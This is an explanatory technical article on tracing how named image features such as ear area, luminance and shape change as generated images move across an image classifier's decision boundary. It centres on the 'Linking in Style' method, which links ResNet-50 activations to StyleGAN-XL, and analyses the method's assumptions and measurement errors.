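# How concepts such as ears or legs change across an image classifier's decision boundary

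## What it means for an image to cross a decision boundary

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "pug", "Chihuahua" or "fire engine". If someone alters the picture little by little, the classifier's answer usually stays the same for a while and then switches to a different class. The classifier's decision boundary is the set of points where its top answer switches from one class to another. Modern classifiers compute their answers from millions of learned numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so what changes in a picture around the switch may be a clue to what the answer depends on.

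In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) moved an artificially generated picture of a pug (the original class) step by step towards Chihuahua (the target class) until the classifier changed its answer. Chihuahuas have large upright ears and pugs have small folded ones, but the breeds also differ in colouring, snout length and build, and these can all shift along the way. The change of answer alone therefore doesn't show whether the classifier switched because of the ears, the colour or something else that nobody measured.

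### From pixels to a class

The main classifier in *Linking in Style* is ResNet-50, a standard convolutional neural network. It passes an image through many layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the numbers in the layer before. The penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, has 2,048 units, so it represents each image as a list of 2,048 activations. This list defines a point r in a 2,048-dimensional space called the representation space, R.

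The step from r to an answer is short. For each class c the network has a list of 2,048 weights, w(c), and one constant, b(c). It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds the constant. The result is the logit, the raw score for that class. *Inspecting class hierarchies in classification-based metric learning models* (2023) gives the usual formulas:

logit(c) = w(c) · r + b(c)

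probability(c) = exp(logit(c)) / sum of exp(logit(k)) over all classes k

The second formula, the softmax function, converts the logits into positive probabilities that sum to one. It keeps their order, so the class with the highest logit is also the most probable, and it is the classifier's answer. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit does not change them.

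### The boundary

Pug and Chihuahua tie where their logits are equal, that is, where

[w(Chihuahua) − w(pug)] · r + [b(Chihuahua) − b(pug)] = 0

This equation describes a hyperplane, which divides the 2,048-dimensional space in two as a line divides a sheet of paper. According to the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), the difference between the two lists of weights is perpendicular to the hyperplane, and the difference between the two scores changes fastest in that direction. The same weights and scores also determine a pug's distance from the hyperplane. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) estimate this distance by dividing the gap between the top two logits by the rate at which the gap changes as r moves.

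In *Dynamics to decision* (2026), the classes tied at a decision boundary must have the highest score of all, because a tie between lower-scoring classes doesn't change the prediction. For example, if "pug" and "Chihuahua" tie at a point where "French bulldog" scores higher than both, the classifier predicts "French bulldog" on either side of the tie. The tied classes don't each need a probability of one half, since other breeds may also have nonzero probability.

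The boundary is flat only in R. The classifier maps an image to R through dozens of layers, so in pixel space the same boundary is a complicated curved surface, and a straight path in one space is generally not straight in the other.

The classifier's answer can also switch abruptly while the dog changes gradually. Suppose that only the two breeds matter, and call the Chihuahua logit minus the pug logit g. The softmax then gives Chihuahua a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−g)). As g rises steadily from −4 to 4, the probability climbs from about 2 per cent to about 98 per cent, with most of the climb near g = 0, while the point r moves at a constant pace. It is therefore unsurprising that Wehrheim and colleagues could not tell the pictures on either side of the boundary apart by eye, and we should not expect the ears to jump in size when the answer changes.

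### Turning activations back into pictures

A point in R is a list of numbers, so seeing what a shift in R looks like requires a second network that makes images. Wehrheim and colleagues used StyleGAN-XL, a generative adversarial network. Such a network has two parts trained against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real photographs. After training, the generator can be used alone to turn a code, which is also a list of numbers, into an image.

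These codes make up the generator's latent space, called W in StyleGAN-XL. Similar codes give similar pictures, so moving a short distance through W changes the picture smoothly. For example, a snout lengthens or a coat grows paler. Older generators of this kind mostly handled a single category, such as faces. StyleGAN-XL covers every class in ImageNet, a large photograph collection that researchers commonly use to train classifiers, so its single latent space contains both pugs and Chihuahuas. A simple fitted map, the linking network, converts each point in R to a code in W, and the generator draws a dog from that code.

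### Counterfactual images and adversarial examples

A counterfactual image is an image altered so that the classifier assigns it to the target class, while the original remains recognisable. In the running example, it is a dog that still resembles the original pug but is classified as "Chihuahua". *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) requires such an image to be valid (the classifier's answer changes), plausible (the picture looks realistic) and close to the original. An arbitrary photograph of a Chihuahua would meet the first two conditions, but it differs from the pug in nearly every respect. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) rejects such comparisons because, with so many differences, they do not isolate the features on which the classifier depends.

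One can write validity and closeness as a search. Starting from an image x, find the image x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y)

Here d is the distance between the two images, d′ measures how far the classifier's output f(x′) still is from the desired class y, and λ sets the balance between the two. The difficulty is that the same search yields adversarial examples, which are images with small changes, usually invisible to people, that make the classifier give a wrong answer. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter et al., 2017) already discussed this link. One well-known method shifts every pixel up or down by the same tiny amount, choosing the direction that moves the score the desired way. The classifier then labels the picture "Chihuahua", although it still looks exactly like the pug.

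Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, concluded that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally the same thing. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagreed and imagined a classifier of handwritten digits that never makes a mistake. The nearest image to a given 3 that this classifier calls a 9 will be a real 9 that looks rather like the 3. That image is a counterfactual even though it is classified correctly, whereas an adversarial example must be misclassified, so none exists for this classifier. The argument seems sound, but it helps less with dog breeds, since a picture halfway between a pug and a Chihuahua may have no correct label.

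Visibility matters more when measuring ears. If the pixel changes are too small to see, the ears have practically the same area, brightness and shape before and after the predicted class switches, so there is no meaningful change to plot.

Freiesleben also explains why a plain search over pixels so often ends in an adversarial example. The training photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, so the nearest image with a different label will probably lie where the classifier had no examples to learn from. The common remedy, which *LeapFactual* (2025) describes, is to put a generator in front of the classifier and allow only changes that produce images the generator can make. This makes a believable dog more likely, but the classifier's answer can still change in a region of R where known examples of the target class are sparse. Gemou and colleagues find some such cases by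 measuring how far the end point lies from those examples (by default, from the twentieth nearest).

### Three meanings of "the representation of ears"

When researchers speak of a classifier's "representation" of a feature such as ears, they may mean the ears visible in an image, which are a patch of pixels with an area, a brightness and a shape. They may also mean activations that respond to ears, such as a unit in R whose value rises when the ears are longer, or the difference ears make to the classifier's answer.

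In their review *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for states inside a brain or a network. A state carries information about ears if it varies with them. The information is usable if a later stage could extract it, and many researchers count it as usable if a weighted sum can extract it. The state is used only if it affects what happens downstream, so a state can carry usable information and still not be used.

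With ResNet-50 one can make this precise, because the last step is itself a weighted sum. Suppose that lengthening the ears moves r in some direction v. The activations then carry information about ears, in a form that the last layer could use. Lengthening the ears changes the gap between the Chihuahua and pug logits by

[w(Chihuahua) − w(pug)] · v

If v runs parallel to the boundary, this product is zero. The ears can then grow and change the activations without changing the balance between pug and Chihuahua. The same direction might still matter a great deal for telling a pug from a third breed.

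*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the selectivity of a unit in a vision network, meaning how specifically it responds to one kind of thing, is a poor guide to its importance for the task. The paper also cites experiments in which manipulating interpretable units changed the network's behaviour. A unit that responds to ears may well matter for the task, but its response alone doesn't show whether it does.

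A concept here is any property that a person can name, such as the area of the ears or the brightness of the legs. A concept curve plots the measured value of one concept along the sequence of images. For ear area, software counts the ear pixels in each generated image, so the curve directly measures the ears in the pictures. Because the linking network and the generator produce these pictures from activations, a growing ear is some evidence that the shift in R was related to ears. This inference depends on both networks, and it leaves open whether the ears made the classifier switch.

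### Why heat maps leave the question open

The more familiar tool for explaining a classification is the heat map, which colours each region of an image by its importance for the result. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes two common kinds. A saliency map shows, for every pixel, how much a small change in that pixel would change the class score. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of a late layer, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. It computes how strongly the class score depends on each feature map and averages that dependence over the image to get one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values. The result shows which regions raise the class score, more coarsely than a saliency map but with less noise.

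Suppose a heat map for the pug is brightest at the ears. The score then depends on something there, but the map doesn't show whether larger, paler or more pointed ears would raise the Chihuahua score. Lang and colleagues say that heat maps in general handle size and colour badly, and that they mark areas where a change might matter without showing what change is needed.

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) discuss a heat map for a Northern Flicker, a type of woodpecker. The map highlights the bird's black eye and red stripe but does not show whether the classifier relied on their colour or their shape. In another example, a classifier estimates people's ages, and the heat maps highlight the eye region for a small child, a young adult and a person over sixty. A finer analysis of the network's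 units linked the three estimates to different features: large irises and round eyes in the child, more visible white of the eye in the young adult, and wrinkles and tear sacs in the oldest person.

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, averaged heat maps by body part over 100 photographs of Chihuahuas, using the classifier VGG16. The eyes ranked first, and the difference between the ears and the head was not statistically significant. The ranking depends partly on how often the software finds each part, because a part it misses is ranked last for that photograph. Even if the ranking is accurate, it shows that the ears are among the important regions but not whether their size, colour or outline makes them important.

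The sign of a gradient shows roughly whether a very small increase in a pixel's brightness would raise or lower the classifier's score, but taking the gradient's magnitude discards this information. The gradient at the original image is not a reliable guide to changes in size or shape. Lengthening an ear, for example, turns a strip of background into fur, which changes many pixels by a large amount at once.

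Heat maps may also not reflect the classifier at all. The survey *xAI-CV* (2025) cites a test in which many methods still produced similar maps after researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones.

In 2024, Wehrheim and colleagues set out to identify the features that matter for an image classifier's decisions. They aimed to turn the classifier's activations into realistic images with an existing generator, then measure automatically, rather than by eye, how named parts of those images change. They wanted to do this for every unit in the penultimate layer and for the path from one class to another across the decision boundary.

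## Generating a sequence of images that crosses the boundary

Training a generator around each new classifier takes a lot of computing. Wehrheim and colleagues instead left ResNet-50 and StyleGAN-XL unchanged and fitted only the network linking them. For each picture, they then searched for a shift in R that changes the classifier's prediction and generated images along that shift.

### Fitting the linking network

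StyleGAN-XL's mapping network combines a list of random numbers, z, with a list of numbers that represents the class (the class embedding) to produce a code w in the latent space W. The generator then draws the image from w. If the class stays fixed at pug, changing z gives different pugs, in other poses or against other backgrounds. The generator's later layers receive no separate class information, so changing w alone can turn one breed into another. This code w is different from w(pug), where the class in brackets means the classifier's list of weights for that class.

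Wehrheim and colleagues generated 5,000 images for each of several classes, all of which ResNet-50 classified correctly. They ran every image through the classifier and recorded its 2,048 activations, r. They already knew the code behind each image, because the generator had made the image from it, so every image supplied a matched pair of w and r without any labelling by hand. A linear regression then predicts the code from the activations:

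f(r) = M · r + m

M is a table of coefficients and m is a list of constants, both fitted by minimizing the sum of squared differences between the true and predicted codes over all the examples. To see what a changed activation pattern looks like, one adds a shift Δr to r, computes f(r + Δr) and passes the result to the generator.

ResNet-50 learned to classify objects, so r may contain little about details such as the exact pattern of the grass behind the dog. Where r lacks such information, the least-squares regression predicts roughly the average code of the training images with similar activations. Some of what appears in a generated picture therefore comes from those averages and from the generator rather than from the classifier's activations.

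Wehrheim and colleagues focused on similar classes, such as dog breeds, which share a general body shape and differ in finer features. They expect a link fitted to more varied classes to bring out larger-scale features instead.

### How well the link works

A linear map can connect two spaces well only if they have a similar arrangement. To test whether R and W do, Wehrheim and colleagues drew 100 examples for five randomly chosen ImageNet classes, and repeated the draw 100 times. They first applied k-means clustering, which sorts points into a given number of groups without using their labels, and compared the groups with the true classes. The groups matched the classes to a similar degree in R and in W. They then used representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience that measures how similar each pair of images is in each space and correlates the two sets of values. The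 correlations were high whether they measured similarity by correlation or by distance.

These two results are weaker support than they may seem, because the generator's design partly explains them. The class embedding is one of the two inputs to w, so codes from different classes should differ regardless of the classifier. *StyleGAN-XL* (2022), which introduced the generator, also describes a training step that penalizes the generator when a separate pretrained classifier, DeiT-small, gives a generated image's intended class a low probability. Five random ImageNet classes can be as different as a mushroom and a fire engine, and two spaces will show a high correlation if they merely keep such classes apart. Measuring ears requires finer agreement between the spaces. Among pugs, a change in R that goes with longer ears must map to codes that produce longer ears.

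The full-cycle test comes closer to this. Wehrheim and colleagues generated an image from a code w, computed the image's activations, predicted a code from them and generated a second image from the predicted code. On newly generated test images, the second image looked very similar to the first. The squared error between the two codes was close to zero and significantly lower than for randomly selected images. A perceptual distance, which compares the two images' activations in another network (MoCo v2), gave a consistent result.

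However, beating a randomly selected image is a fairly easy test. Ears also cover a small part of the picture, so a reconstruction can score well overall and still get them slightly wrong. For plotting ear area, the most direct check would be to compare the ear area in the first and second pictures over many test images.

A more flexible link brought little improvement for ResNet-50. In the *Supplementary Material*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube tried two small neural networks, each with one hidden layer, in place of the regression. The first minimised the same squared error in the code. The second was also trained to match the code along the ten directions in which the training codes vary most, since earlier work had found that such directions capture most of the variation in the generated images. Over 1,000 test images, the linear and non-linear links performed similarly, both on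 the codes and on three measures of image similarity.

They repeated the comparison with two standard convolutional networks, AlexNet and DenseNet-201, and with IP-IRM, which has the ResNet-50 architecture but is designed to keep different properties of an image in separate parts of its representation. The three kinds of link again performed similarly for AlexNet and IP-IRM. For DenseNet-201, which had the largest representation space of the classifiers they compared, the non-linear links did better than the linear one. Whether a linear link performs as well as a non-linear one therefore needs checking for each classifier. The choice also affects the image sequence, because only a linear link keeps straight paths straight.

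The method did not extend to vision transformers, a newer type of classifier that encodes an image region by region. Wehrheim and colleagues say this is because W has no matching division into regions. The method worked for ResNet-50 classifiers trained to classify faces by gender or ethnicity, even though the face generator was trained on different photographs.

All of these tests use activations from complete, ordinary images. Shifting a pug's activations halfway to Chihuahua may produce activations unlike those of any training image, but a linear formula will still return a code for them. Good reconstruction of pugs and Chihuahuas is therefore only indirect evidence that the pictures between them are faithful to the classifier.

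### Searching for a shift towards the target class

To find the shift for a pug, Wehrheim and colleagues minimise a loss with three terms:

L(Δr) = −logit(Chihuahua) + 0.6 · logit(pug) − 10 · S

Both logits refer to the shifted point r + Δr. The first term rewards a higher Chihuahua score and the second a lower pug score. S is the identity term, which they included to keep the dog recognisable. It is the cosine similarity between the code before the shift and the code after it:

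S = f(r) · f(r + Δr) / (|f(r)| · |f(r + Δr)|)

S equals 1 when the two codes point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. S has a weight of 10, so a fall of 0.1 cancels out one extra point on the Chihuahua logit. Cosine similarity ignores length, so this term does not penalize a code that only becomes longer, even if the picture changes. The weights 0.6 and 10 were chosen empirically.

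The search starts from a random shift and improves it by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. After a step, the generator can produce the image for the current shift, and the classifier can classify it. The search ends when the classifier classifies the image as a Chihuahua or after 2,000 steps, whichever comes first. Different random starts lead to different final shifts.

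Because the logits are linear in R, one can work out the effect of the first two terms by algebra. This is a derivation from the formulas and not a measured result. The two class terms push the activations in the direction

w(Chihuahua) − 0.6 · w(pug)

This expression doesn't contain r, so the class terms push every pug in exactly the same direction, whatever its pose, coat or ears. Only the identity term and the random start can make the shift differ between pugs. If ears grow in the sequences of a hundred different pugs, the results may largely show what one direction in R looks like after it passes through the link and the generator, rather than provide a hundred independent confirmations.

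The push also does not take the shortest route to the boundary. One can rewrite it as

[w(Chihuahua) − w(pug)] + 0.4 · w(pug)

The part in square brackets is perpendicular to the boundary. The remainder alone would raise the pug logit, and how much this matters depends on how similar the two lists of weights are. For lists of equal magnitude, the push deviates from the perpendicular by about 14 degrees if they are at right angles. If their cosine similarity is instead above 0.6, which is conceivable for two small dogs, the push raises both logits, and the Chihuahua logit ends up higher because it rises faster. Such a sequence could include changes that make the animal more typical of both breeds, as well as changes that distinguish them.

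Lastly, the loss has no term for the size of the shift. The class terms keep falling as long as the activations move in the direction of the push, while the identity term can vary by at most 20 points because S lies between −1 and 1. So nothing in the loss stops the search near the boundary. The change stays small mainly because the search ends as soon as the picture counts as a Chihuahua.

### From the shift to a sequence of frames

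Once the search has found the final shift Δr, Wehrheim and colleagues take evenly spaced points along the straight line from r in the direction of Δr and generate one image, or frame, from each. They don't use the intermediate steps of the search as frames. The frame at position t along the line is f(r + t · Δr). The first frame, at t = 0, is the reconstruction of the pug from its activations, which can differ slightly from the original picture.

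In the supplement's examples, the classifier's prediction switches between the last two frames, as expected if the search stops at the first success. Seeing how a concept changes after the switch requires continuing along the same line. The pug sequence in the main paper does this and ends with an image well inside the target class.

"Crossing the boundary" can refer to two different events along this line. The first occurs where the pug and Chihuahua logits, computed directly from r + t · Δr, are equal. The difference between them changes at a constant rate along the line, so this point in R can be calculated exactly without generating any images. The second occurs where the classifier's prediction changes when the image generated at each t is run through the whole network. The image's activations generally differ from r + t · Δr because neither the link nor the generator is perfect.

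The two crossings happen at the same t only if converting activations to a picture and back preserves the relevant differences accurately. Suppose the tie in R falls at t = 0.4 and the answer for the generated pictures changes at t = 0.6. If the ears stop growing at t = 0.5, they stop after the first crossing but before the second. Anyone who writes that "the ears stopped growing after the boundary" therefore needs to specify which crossing they mean.

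Wehrheim and colleagues define the boundary in R, but their stopping rule depends on how the classifier labels the generated image. In their plots, they place the boundary midway between the last image assigned to the original class and the first assigned to the target class. With eleven evenly spaced images, this line can be off by up to a twentieth of the path in either direction. Using more images reduces that error, but the generated image's classification can still change at a different point from the crossing in R.

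When they analyzed how many units a shift involves, they sent the shifted activations through the link and the generator and back into the classifier, and reported only directions that the system could actually reach. They did this because R need not be continuous, so a list of activations between two real ones may be one that no image produces. The same check would be useful for any sequence of frames, since it shows how far each frame's activations are from the ones it is meant to depict.

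### Why the probability jumps while the picture hardly changes

With a linear link, a straight path in R is also a straight path in W. This again follows from the formula:

f(r + t · Δr) = f(r) + t · (M · Δr)

With a linear link, equal steps in R become equal steps in W, all in the same direction, so the code crosses the boundary at the same pace as it moves everywhere else. With a non-linear link, such as those that performed better for DenseNet-201, the path in W can bend and the code's pace can vary.

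The formula also implies that some changes in R may not affect the picture. If M · Δr is zero, the code and the picture stay the same, although the logits may change. Such changes in R must exist whenever W has fewer dimensions than R.

An invented example shows how the softmax function can make the probability rise steeply while the ears grow steadily. The classifier has only two classes, and g, the Chihuahua logit minus the pug logit, rises evenly from −10 to 10 along the path. The ears also grow evenly, from 500 to 1,000 pixels. Their even growth is a simplification, because even steps in W do not guarantee even growth in the picture.

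| Position on the path | Logit difference g | Probability of Chihuahua | Ear area in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0.00005 | 500 |
| 0.25 | −5 | 0.007 | 625 |
| 0.40 | −2 | 0.12 | 700 |
| 0.45 | −1 | 0.27 | 725 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 750 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.73 | 775 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 0.88 | 800 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 0.993 | 875 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.99995 | 1,000 |

In the middle tenth of the path, the probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73, while the ears grow by only 50 pixels, or about 7 per cent. In the first quarter, the ears grow by 125 pixels, or 25 per cent, but the probability rises by less than one percentage point. A person looking at the frames would see more change in the first quarter than in the middle tenth.

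How sudden the jump looks depends on the range of g. If g ran from −5 to 5, the middle tenth of the path would take the probability only from 0.38 to 0.62. If g ran from −20 to 20, the same stretch would take it from 0.12 to 0.88. A classifier that produces larger logits therefore appears to decide more abruptly, even if the images along the path are identical. These numbers are exact for logits read directly in R. When the classifier scores the generated images instead, g may not rise at an even rate, but the softmax function compresses both ends of the scale in the same way.

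Consistent with this, Wehrheim and colleagues observed that the Chihuahua probability in their sequences changed rapidly at the boundary, while two common measures of the difference between images, squared pixel error and the perceptual distance LPIPS, changed smoothly across it. They describe this as a failure of the measures to capture the abrupt transition, but the derivation suggests that the images may contain no abrupt transition to capture. The measures are still limited, because they do not show whether the ears, the coat or the background changed.

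*When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, October 2026) shows how much the choice of scale can matter. It examines diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Khilar trained a classifier to recognise images at many levels of noise, using CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. For a pair of classes such as cat and dog, the classifier's log-odds z are the difference between the two logits. A histogram of z over many images has one hump at high noise and two at low noise. Khilar took the noise level at which the second hump appears as the moment when the two classes separate.

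When Khilar replaced z with tanh(z/2), which squashes large values, these transitions moved by a median factor of 4.5. Because tanh(z/2) equals 2p − 1, where p is the two-class probability, this amounts to changing from logits to probabilities. The order in which pairs of classes separated changed much less. On both scales, that order agreed well (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.88) with a measurement that needs more computation, in which Khilar restarted generation many times from half-finished images and counted how often each class came out.

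Khilar measured when a population of noisy images splits into two groups, which is a different event from one image changing class. The squashing does not change the point where z is zero, so the decision boundary does not move. But it can shift where a curve seems to start rising or level off. It is therefore safer to compare a concept curve with both the logit difference and the probability, and to give more weight to the order of events than to their exact positions.

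### Changing the class inside the generator

In the supplement, Wehrheim and colleagues also describe the reverse approach, in which the generator determines what changes and the classifier only labels the results. They keep the random numbers z that produced a pug and replace the pug's class embedding with the Chihuahua's. In StyleGAN-XL, images generated from the same z tend to have similar viewpoints and general features across classes, so the result is a Chihuahua in much the same pose. They then move in a straight line through W from the pug's code to the Chihuahua's and generate the images in between.

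They ran these pictures through the classifier and looked for the units in R whose activations changed most. Varying such units one at a time changed the pictures in recognisable ways, such as in colour or ear shape.

More features change in the generator-side sequence, because no term in the procedure keeps the shift in W small. The features that change are those the generator learned to associate with the two breeds, whether or not the classifier uses them, so this sequence is a helpful comparison for the classifier-driven one. If ears grow by a similar amount in both, their growth in the classifier-driven sequence may reflect how StyleGAN-XL generates Chihuahuas as much as what ResNet-50 has learned about them.

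### Other ways to make such sequences

Many methods skip the linking network and search the generator's latent space directly, by following the classifier's gradient back through the generator. According to *LeapFactual*, this gives a continuous space to move through, but the gradient can shrink to almost nothing, and the method only works with classifiers whose gradient can be computed. Other methods train the generator on the classifier's output, as Lang and colleagues did in 2021, so that changing the requested output changes the picture. This usually requires a new generator for each classifier, and the latent spaces of different classes may be disconnected, which makes intermediate frames hard to produce. Adding a classifier's gradient at each step of noise removal steers a diffusion model's picture towards a class. In 2026, Khilar used a form of this steering to correct how often a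 model generated each class, with no loss of image quality on the standard measure, and Oueslati and colleagues used diffusion models for counterfactual images. The half-finished pictures in a diffusion run are too noisy to serve as frames between a pug and a Chihuahua, but one could generate a series of finished pictures with increasingly strong steering. *LeapFactual*, from 2025, uses flow matching, which trains a network to predict the direction and speed at which points should move from one distribution to another. The method runs this flow backwards under the original class to remove class information from the latent code, then forwards under the target class to add new class information. One network serves all classes, and the method needs no gradient from the classifier, so even human annotators can take the classifier's place. The method is also meant to carry the image beyond the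 classifier's learned boundary to where the true class changes, which is a different goal from recording what happens at the learned boundary.

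## Measuring ears, legs and other parts along the sequence

To plot the area of a dog's ears, software has to separate the ears from the head in every frame and count their pixels. Wehrheim and colleagues knew of no public dataset that marks animal parts in enough detail, so they labelled a few images by hand and trained a small segmentation network on them. For dogs, the network marks nine parts, and five measurements of each part give 45 numbers per image.

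### Labelling parts from a few examples

They adapted a method from *Repurposing GANs for One-shot Semantic Part Segmentation* (Tritrong, Rewatbowornwong and Suwajanakorn, 2021). A generator such as StyleGAN builds a picture in layers, from a coarse grid of activations to a fine one. The method enlarges all the grids to the same size and stacks them, so each pixel has a list of the activations at its position in every layer, in addition to its colour. A small network then learns to predict from this list which part the pixel belongs to.

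A few labels are enough because a generator that draws ears in the right place already has activations that differ between ear and cheek. Tritrong and colleagues tested this with a single labelled face. They measured intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the predicted and hand-drawn regions divided by the number in at least one. A perfect match scores 100 per cent. A segmenter that only computed weighted sums of each pixel's activations scored 74.0 per cent, and the best convolutional network they tried scored 77.9 per cent.

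The labels determine what counts as a part. When Tritrong and colleagues drew arbitrary shapes on a face, the network found the same meaningless regions on other faces. "Ear" in a concept curve therefore means whatever the labeller outlined as an ear, such as the whole ear flap or only its visible inner side.

To save computation, Wehrheim and colleagues read only every second layer of the generator and produced masks of 128 by 128 pixels instead of 256 by 256. They labelled five images per class and trained a network with three convolutional layers for 100 passes through those images. The dog labels are nose, snout, eyes, ears, tongue, head, body, legs and tail. Birds have seven labels, including beak and wing, and fungi have only cap and stem. They trained the dog model on five breeds, and its masks also looked good on other breeds.

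Each pixel gets one label, so "head" covers only the parts of the head not labeled as ears, eyes, snout, nose or tongue. If the ears spread over pixels previously labeled "head", the head area falls even though the skull hasn't changed. The nine area curves are therefore not independent.

### The five measures

The area of a part is the number of pixels with its label. A mask has 16,384 pixels, so ears of 600 pixels fill about 3.7 per cent of the picture. Area also depends on how large the dog appears. If the dog becomes 10 per cent taller and wider, every part gains 21 per cent in area. Wehrheim and colleagues correct for zoom in a separate method that tracks matching points between images, but they segment each image on its own. Dividing ear area by the area of the whole dog would remove most of the effect of the dog's size.

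Luminance is brightness, and entropy serves as their measure of how smooth a part looks. Their paper gives no formula for either. The usual choice for luminance is the average brightness of the part's pixels. For entropy, the usual formula is Shannon's, where p(i) is the share of the part's pixels at brightness level i:

H = −sum of p(i) · log₂ p(i) over all levels i

The entropy H is zero if every pixel has the same brightness, and one if half the pixels have one brightness and half another. It does not depend on where the pixels are. An ear with a black half and a white half has the same entropy as one with fine, equal black and white stripes, although most people would call the first smoother.

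For shape and orientation, the software fits an ellipse to the part. The documentation of scikit-image's *skimage.measure*, a Python module for measuring images, describes the standard procedure. The ellipse has the same second moments as the region, meaning that its pixels spread out equally far in each direction. If the ellipse has length a and width b, its eccentricity is

e = √(1 − (b/a)²)

A circle has eccentricity 0, and the value approaches 1 as the ellipse gets longer and thinner. Stretching a circle until it is twice as long as it is wide raises its eccentricity from 0 to 0.87, but doubling the length again raises it only to 0.97. An eccentricity curve can therefore flatten while the ears continue to lengthen at a steady rate.

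The angle is the direction of the ellipse's long axis. In scikit-image it runs from −90 to 90 degrees, because an ellipse looks the same after half a turn. A snout that tilts from 89 to 91 degrees therefore goes from 89 to −89 in the data, and the plot shows a jump of 178 degrees for a turn of two. For a nearly round part such as an eye, the angle means little, since a few pixels can swing the long axis from one direction to another. If the software fits a single ellipse to both ears instead of one to each, that ellipse would mostly reflect how far apart the ears are.

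Some of the 45 numbers may be missing. A dog with its mouth closed has no tongue pixels, so the tongue's area is zero and its luminance and angle are undefined. If a tongue appears halfway along the sequence, the luminance and angle curves begin abruptly there, with values from only a few pixels.

Wehrheim and colleagues used the original image as the reference for every curve and normalised the values, but they don't specify the formula. Two common formulas give quite different results. Suppose the tail grows from 100 to 110 pixels while the ears grow from 600 to 1,200. Dividing each change by the starting value gives 0.1 for the tail and 1 for the ears. Dividing each change by the largest change in the same curve gives 1 for both, so a 10% increase in the tail looks as large as a doubling of the ears. Readers need the original units to tell a small change from a large one.

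### How accurate the masks are

To validate the masks, Wehrheim and colleagues labelled another five images per class and compared their labels with the network's predictions. The intersection over union (IoU) was particularly high for fungi. For dogs and birds, it appeared to rise with the part's size and frequency. Most errors were along the borders of the parts.

Ears can be hard to segment. With ten labelled faces, Tritrong and colleagues reached an IoU of 90.0 per cent for the face and 74.0 for the eyes, but only 27.0 for the ears. Eyes are small too, so size can't fully explain the low score for ears. Part of the reason may be that hair often hides human ears. The scores also come from real photographs, and the method first has to search for a code that reproduces each photograph. Generated frames don't need that step, so segmentation may be much more accurate for dog ears.

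Legs are difficult for another reason. Tritrong and colleagues point out that horses have no clearly visible border between the legs and the body, and that they appear in many poses. Their horse masks improved markedly with a few more labelled horses. For faces, the overall score rose from 77.9 per cent with one labelled image to 83.9 with five, but only to 85.2 with ten.

IoU itself partly explains why small parts score worse. According to *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing measures for image analysis, IoU penalises small structures too heavily when sizes vary a lot, because a region's border grows more slowly than its area. If a mask misses a one-pixel rim around a square part, the IoU is 81 per cent when the part is 20 pixels wide and about 93 per cent when it is 60 pixels wide. *Boundary IoU* (2021) proposes a measure that focuses on pixels near the outline, which reduces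 the advantage of large objects but scores small ones much as before.

For a concept curve, however, the small part's harsher score is appropriate, because the missing rim reduces its measured area by 19 per cent and that of the large part by less than 7 per cent. A 10 per cent change in the area of the eyes could easily be a border error, while the same change in the body probably isn't.

### When the error shifts along the sequence

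Wehrheim and colleagues argue that border errors have little effect on their results as long as they are consistent across the sequence, because they measure changes in the mask. One can test this argument with simple algebra. Let A(t) be the true ear area at position t and E(t) the error of the mask, in pixels. The measured change since the start is

[A(t) − A(0)] + [E(t) − E(0)]

If the error is the same in every frame, the second bracket is zero and the argument holds exactly. It also holds for percentage changes if the mask always misses the same fraction of the ear. For example, if the mask misses a tenth of the ear in every frame, the measured growth in pixels is a tenth too small, but the measured size still doubles when the ear doubles.

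But if the error changes with the breed, the second bracket becomes part of the curve. Suppose a dog's ears cover 800 pixels in every frame. At the pug end they lie folded against the head, and the network detects only 600 of those pixels. At the Chihuahua end they stand up against a plain background, and it detects 780. The curve then shows the ears growing by 30 per cent when their size hasn't changed. Real ears would also change size, so the curve would mix false growth with true growth.

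Tritrong and colleagues found that their car segmenter sometimes failed on unrealistic cars and on cars that appeared unusually large or small. Frames between two breeds may be unusual in the same way. A change in colour or texture could also mislead a segmenter. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) tests for this problem by changing a region's surface pattern, surroundings or material and checking whether the segmenter still identifies the region correctly. Moving from one breed to another can change the coat, the surroundings and the ears at once.

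The validation doesn't settle the matter, because the labelled test images are examples of each class, not successive frames of a sequence. Equal IoU at both ends wouldn't settle it either, because IoU doesn't show whether a mask is too large or too small. Suppose the true ear area is 1,000 pixels at both ends. A mask that covers 900 of them and nothing else has an IoU of 90 per cent, and so does a mask that covers all 1,000 plus 111 pixels of background. If the first error occurs at the pug end and the second at the Chihuahua end, the measured area grows by 23 per cent while the IoU stays at 90 per cent.

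Errors in the mask also affect measured luminance. Suppose the ear has a brightness of 60, the background has a brightness of 200, and a tenth of the pixels labelled "ear" are really background. The measured brightness is then 74. If the share of background pixels falls to a twentieth, the measurement drops to 67, and the ear seems to darken although its fur has not changed colour.

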